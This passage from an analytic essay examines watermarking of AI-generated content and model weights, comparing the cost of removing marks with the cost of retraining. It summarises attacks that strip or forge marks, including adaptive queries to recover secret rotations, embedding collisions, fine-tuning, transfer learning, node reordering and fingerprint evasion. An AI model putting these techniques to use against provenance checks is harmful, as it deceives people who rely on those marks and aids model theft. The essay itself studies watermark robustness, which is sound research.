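A real service would be harder to attack because it accepts pictures, and the detector can only estimate the latent behind each one. Even with 1,000 accounts that each sent a picture every second, the queries would take just over three days. But the attacker would have to make them only once, since every marked picture uses the same matrix. An attacker with an accurate copy of the detector would not need accounts.

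### A new rotation for every picture

Lee and Chang's own scheme combines a permanent secret rotation with a new one for each picture. The generator draws a random number and uses a pseudorandom code to store it in the signs of the first half of the latent. It then uses a secret key to turn the same number into a pattern of signs for the second half. The number also determines the picture's new rotation, which mixes the second half. Finally, the permanent rotation mixes the whole latent.

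The detector reverses the permanent rotation, reads the random number from the first half, and uses it to reverse the one-time rotation. It then checks the signs in the second half. It reports a mark only if both halves are intact enough.

The proof depends on making the second half more fragile than the first. For latents of 16,384 numbers, the first half must tolerate a share of flipped signs at least 3.7 percentage points higher than the second. An attacker who doesn't know the rotations damages both halves about equally, so any change strong enough to break the first half almost certainly breaks the second too. Once the second half breaks, the answer is "no" whether or not the first survives. The answers therefore depend almost entirely on the second half and reveal practically nothing about the permanent axes that protect the first.

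The attacker may still discover which directions belong to each half, without learning the axes inside them. If the attacker puts the whole change, of length ε, into one half, the hidden axes make it act like random noise spread over d/2 numbers, where d is the size of the latent. The average squared change to each number is then 2ε²/d. Noise spread over all d numbers would need a length of √2·ε to have the same effect on that half. The theorem therefore limits any efficient attacker in this game to the success of random noise √2 times as large. An attacker who did noticeably better could distinguish the permanent axes from randomly rotated ones, which the earlier part of the proof rules out.

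In tests, the recovery attack revealed almost nothing about the new scheme's permanent rotation, with an average alignment of at most 0.01. Flipping the signs of the smallest numbers worked no better than adding noise. At a distance of 30, nearly a quarter of a typical latent's length, each method removed the basic mark from 8% of pictures. The mark usually survived compression and added noise, but Lee and Chang did not test the crop that defeated the earlier image scheme.

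The guarantee does not cover attackers who choose queries based on earlier answers. Lee and Chang outline how such an attack might work. The attacker applies the recovery method to a single marked latent and learns the axes of the latent's second half. This latent's one-time rotation stays the same throughout the queries. The attacker then sends versions of the latent that are unchanged along those axes, so the answers depend only on the first half. With enough queries, this would probably reveal the permanent axes, which the attacker could use on every other picture.

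Lee and Chang expect query limits to slow attackers who must wait for answers. However, the attack they outline seems to need only two large batches of queries, and an attacker could divide each batch among many accounts. They think a scheme secure against this attack would probably have to do without a permanent rotation. They leave to future work the problem of how the detector would learn the one-time rotation used instead.

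### What signatures can and can't fix

An attacker can forge a watermark once its key is published, because the detector uses the same key that makes the mark. A digital signature avoids this problem, because checking it doesn't require the signing key. Companies already use signatures in files. For example, when Claude produces a supported image file, it attaches a signed note to the metadata, which anyone can check with a free public tool. But taking a screenshot or saving the picture in another format can remove the note.

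In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues showed how to put a signature into the wording of a text. The model writes an opening passage normally, and the provider signs a hash of it. The model then writes a series of short blocks, each of which encodes one bit of the signature in its hash. If a block's hash gives the wrong bit, the model rewrites the block, so each block takes two attempts on average. A reader with the public key can recover the signature from the blocks and check it against the opening passage.

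The signature prevents forgery but not removal. Changing a word in the opening passage changes the passage's hash, so the signature no longer matches. Milis and colleagues point out that the detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original text. If a signature had 400 bits and each bit took five words, that stretch would be more than 2,000 words long. The provider can repeat signatures throughout a long document, but an attacker can also spread changes throughout it.

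In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a signed mark can in principle be robust to editing, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once. The provider would sign an embedding that summarises what the content shows, rather than the exact content. A compressed or slightly cropped picture should have nearly the same embedding as the original, so the signature would still be valid.

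A forger can exploit this tolerance by copying the signature from a genuine picture and adjusting a different picture until its embedding is close to the signed one. This engineered collision would make the detector accept the forged picture as genuine. Forgers can search for collisions on their own computers, because a public detector has to include the network that calculates the embedding.

A secure scheme would need an embedding that stays the same under every harmless edit but differs between any two pictures with different content, even when someone is searching for a collision. According to the 2025 paper, building one would take a major advance in deep learning. The picture must also carry the signature in a form that anyone can read but attackers can't easily erase. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still knew of no signature-based text watermark that was robust, fast and publicly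 verifiable.

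## Measured removal costs compared with retraining

Every scheme so far fails against some attacker who can train, rewrite or query enough. An owner may therefore settle for a watermark that costs about as much to remove as building the model anew. The removal cost ratio is the cost of removing the watermark divided by the cost of obtaining an equally good unwatermarked model. A thief who removes the watermark saves nothing at a ratio of 1, but saves 99.9% of the cost of a new model at a ratio of one in a thousand.

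Retraining is a reasonable standard for judging removal because a thief can always retrain the model, so no owner can make removal take more resources than retraining does. The ratio between the two also lets owners compare watermarks whose proofs have nothing in common.

Researchers can only measure attacks that somebody has tried, so a new attack may lower any measured ratio of removal cost to retraining cost. Only one person has to pay for removal if that person then posts the cleaned weights. If training costs $50, even a ratio of 1 deters nobody, because removing the watermark also costs only $50.

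### What belongs on each side

| | Removing the mark | Obtaining an equally good unmarked model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The attack, plus failed attempts | Full training, plus failed experiments, or just a download |
| Data | Inputs like those the model handles, often without labels | A full training set |
| Queries | Answers from the marked model, and from a detector if there is one | None |
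| Expertise | Knowing which attack suits the mark | Knowing how to train a model this good |
| Lost quality | Whatever the attack damages | Any shortfall against the marked model |
| Remaining risk | The chance that the owner still finds the mark | The false positive rate |

The resources needed to remove a watermark are hard to combine into one figure, because one attacker may already have data that another can't get. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a case where data matters most. Developers often train on text from a language model because they lack real examples. Fine-tuning on real examples removed the watermarks that such text left in their models, but a developer with enough real examples would have had little need for generated ones. Fine-tuning also made the models' performance less stable, so the developer would have to choose the data carefully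 and try many settings.

### Eleven marks on image classifiers

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured removal costs for image classifiers. They tested 11 watermarks, including DAWN and those of Uchida and colleagues and Adi and colleagues, and drew their attacks from a survey of 29 methods. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer found the watermark and the network lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

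Most of the schemes did not specify how strong a match must be to prove theft. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried 100 random keys on 20 to 30 unmarked networks and set each threshold so that an unmarked network would pass about 5% of the time. This favors the owner, since a court would want a stricter threshold, which would make the watermark easier to remove.

No watermark withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by three points for one watermark and by at most two for the rest.

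The most effective single attack was transfer learning, in which the thief takes a network someone else trained on different pictures and trains it further on the marked network's outputs.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training an unmarked network | 1 hour | 100 hours, about $43 |
| Transfer learning | About 40% of the training time | 23 hours, about $10 |
| Images the thief needs | About 5,000 | At least 500,000 |

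On ImageNet, removing a watermark took about 0.23 times as much computing as retraining. Two of the eleven watermarks survived transfer learning, but combining it with one more standard technique removed all eleven. The paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10. According to its text, transfer learning removed every watermark, but one of its tables lists DAWN as surviving.

Some marks take far less effort to remove. DeepSigns puts its mark in the activity of hidden nodes, and reordering those nodes removed it with almost no effort. The same attack left Uchida and colleagues' mark intact, probably because that mark averages over the filters in its layer. Reordering the nodes in the preceding layer should still scramble the numbers its detector uses.

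The figure of 0.23 compares the thief with someone who trains from random weights. An honest developer with labelled photographs could start from the same free network as the thief and would presumably also finish in about 23 hours. Compared with that developer, the thief uses about the same amount of computing, a ratio close to 1, and the thief's only saving is not needing labels. The experiments also suggest that data limits attackers more than computing does. Attackers who had only unrelated photographs failed, because their copies kept almost every mark on CIFAR-10 and were too inaccurate on ImageNet.

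Lukas and colleagues conclude that computing costs too little to deter anyone. They are clearly right about these networks, because saving $33 is not enough reason to steal a model. But the networks were small even by 2021 standards, and the result can't be extended to a model that costs millions to train.

### Language models since 2025

Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) concluded in their survey, *SoK*, that watermarks for language models weren't ready for use. They tested seven watermarks on the outputs of four models with about seven billion weights each. Removal attacks often succeeded, but they raised perplexity to between two and six times its previous level, in the worst case from 39 to 241.

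Much of this damage came from the watermark rather than the attack. The same model without a watermark had a perplexity of 3.5. The survey's main criticism was that watermarks degrade the text, and it reported average increases in perplexity ranging from 21% to about 1,000%. Later attacks also do less damage, and so does simple rewording by a language model.

Like OpenMark, other marks in the weights can fade without loss of fluency. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, fine-tuned marked versions of Llama-2-7B on ordinary web text. At about 16,000 tokens per step, 2,500 steps used 41 million tokens. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%.

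| Mark | Before | After 500 steps | After 2,500 steps | Perplexity, before and after 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, trained into the weights | 99% | 35% | 22% | 6.6, then 5.5 |
| KTH, trained into the weights | 81% | 9% | 10% | 9.7, then 5.7 |
| Christ and colleagues' biases | 98% | 24% | 23% | 7.5, then 7.0 |
| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 29% | 7.5, then 7.1 |

Perplexity fell in every row. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that ordinary training repairs the mark as if it were damage to the model. Removal can therefore improve the model, making the entry for lost quality negative.

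Training a mark in with more text helped OpenMark last longer, but the gain can be small for the amount of text added. In a test on a much smaller model, GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues trained in the KGW mark with either about 40 million or nine billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, detection at a false positive rate of 1% was 47% with the smaller amount and 63% with the larger. In the larger run, the owner used over 200 times as many tokens as the attacker but lost more than a third of the detections. Using more than about 1.4 billion tokens to train the mark in brought no further gain.

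Some newer watermarks survive fine-tuning better. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the detector still found the mark in 60% to 66% of texts, compared with 17% to 19% for KGW and 37% to 39% for a version of GaussMark. Most of the loss came in the first 500 steps, so more training of the same kind might not remove much more.

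*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) reports a mark that stayed detectable after every attack tried when the effective share of watermarked material was 6.6%. At half that share, some models lost the mark. "Detectable" here meant a p-value below 0.05, which one unmarked model in 20 would reach by chance. After the longest fine-tuning, two of the models had p-values of about 0.0015 and 0.0004. This is stronger evidence, but still too weak for an owner checking thousands of models, because some unmarked ones could score as low by chance.

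A mark that appears only in response to a trigger did better still. In *R-CoT* (2026), detection stayed above 95% after one round of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. An honest customer does that sort of training, but a determined thief would try other things. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten schemes that identify a model by its answers to secret queries. Eight failed on every query, and the other two on 94% and 65%, while the models stayed useful. These attacks interfere with queries and answers while the model is running, so they don't need anything like a training run.

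### One weak mark, two uses

Whether these attacks count as removal depends on what the owner wants to prove. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that an owner can pool evidence from many outputs of one model.

In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector still found the KGW watermark in about 17% of texts after fine-tuning, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fine-tuning therefore hardly removes the evidence of theft if the owner can collect many texts from the suspect model. Out of 100 texts, about 17 should test positive, compared with about one from an unmarked model. If the texts are independent, an unmarked model would produce 17 or more positives less than once in a trillion tries.

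The same mark is almost useless for labelling individual texts. If a platform scans a million documents and 1,000 of them come from the fine-tuned model, the detector will flag about 170 of those and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged documents will have come from the model.

The removal costs measured in the experiments also don't account for a thief being unsure whether the watermark is gone. The researchers had the key, so they knew when to stop.

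### The ratio for a large open model

Inkling is a language model from Thinking Machines, which Forkast places among developers of open-weight models. According to *Inkling*, a page from Doubleword, which hosted the model, it has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Its training data was more than 45 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

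Suppose Inkling carried one of the marks in Gloaguen and colleagues' table, and an attacker fine-tuned it on 41 million tokens, as they did with Llama-2-7B. The fine-tuning would take about 10¹⁹ operations. The removal cost ratio for computing would be 41 million divided by 45 trillion, or about one in 1.1 million.

Hosted training prices allow a rough cost estimate. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training a model with eight billion weights on Tinker, a fine-tuning service run by Thinking Machines. If the price rises in proportion to the number of active weights, training Inkling would cost about $2.25 per million tokens. The removal attempt would then cost about $90, and training on 45 trillion tokens would cost about $100 million. The $100 million estimate excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and the $90 estimate excludes failed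 attacks.

The weakest assumption is that a model this large loses its watermark as quickly as one with seven billion weights, which nobody seems to have measured. But even if Inkling needed a thousand times as much text, the ratio would be only about one in 1,100.

The ratio depends much more on its denominator, the cost of getting an equally good unmarked model. Doubleword stopped serving Inkling on October 30, 2026, and recommended that customers switch to Nemotron 3 Ultra. If Nemotron 3 Ultra serves an attacker's purposes as well as Inkling and has no watermark, the denominator is only the cost of downloading it. The ratio is then far above 1, even though Inkling's watermark is no harder to remove. Nasery and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has no other model of the same quality. That assumption is reasonable for the best models, but much less so for a model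 like Inkling that a host has already replaced.

### A standard that moves

Even without a free substitute, the computing needed for retraining, against which removal is compared, falls every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

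The decline seems to be faster for recent models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They estimated from three families of Llama models how much extra computing raises capability, then attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The uncertainty ranges from no decline to a 50-fold decline a year, mainly because the three families gave very different results. The researchers also had too little data to test whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

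If the computing needed to replace Inkling fell sixfold a year, it would be 216 times lower after three years. If removing the mark still took the same amount of computing, the ratio of removal to replacement would rise from one in 1.1 million to about one in 5,000. With a 50-fold yearly fall, it would reach about one in nine. Better methods may also reduce the computing needed for removal, which would slow the rise. The ratio would rise only because the model had become easier to replace, and so less worth protecting, not because the mark had become stronger.

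Scarce data and secret training methods can lower the ratio of removal cost to retraining cost. If only one hospital group has the images that a diagnostic model needs, or only one company knows how to train a model that well, replacing the model may be impossible at any price. Removing the watermark from a stolen copy may still cost no more than it would for an easily replaced model, because the weights already contain what the data and methods produced. The ratio is then lowest when the owner has the most to lose, so an owner should also consider the absolute cost of removal and how long the model will stay hard to replace.

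### A casual user, a company and a state

The same mark presents very different costs to different attackers.

| | Computing | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Hosted training for tens or hundreds of dollars | Public text and images | Published tools |
| Company | Rented or owned data centres | Its own records, and data it can license | Staff who can train models and devise new attacks |
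| State | Whatever it chooses to fund | Also what it can demand or steal | Possibly the owner's key |

Casual users can now work with very large models. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement opened the service to everyone and included Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* labels Inkling "peft", for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the detector still found the KGW watermark in 52% of texts after 2,500 steps of a common method of this type, compared with 22% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of Inkling is impractical for most individuals, since at 16 bits per weight the model alone would fill about 25 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. A casual user is more likely to download a different model, or a copy of Inkling from which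 someone else has removed the watermark.

A company can afford full fine-tuning, and a rich one can also afford to replace the model. Forkast reports that Thinking Machines, for example, raised $2 billion in its first funding round and has a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems. The greater concern is the legal risk that remains after removal. Suppose a company removes a mark for $90 but still has a one in ten chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. The expected loss is $100 million, about the estimated price of training Inkling from the start. Removal then costs about as much as retraining, even though the computing for it costs only about a millionth as much. The mark works in this case because the company can't be sure the mark is gone and can be held liable in court.

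A state that uses a stolen model in secret is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit, and the owner may never get to test the model. A state could also obtain the watermark key by legal order or by breaking into the owner's systems, then use it to check that the watermark is gone. It may not know how to train a model equal to the very best ones, which makes theft attractive. Cheap removal adds to the attraction, but the cost of removal would hardly affect the state's decision.
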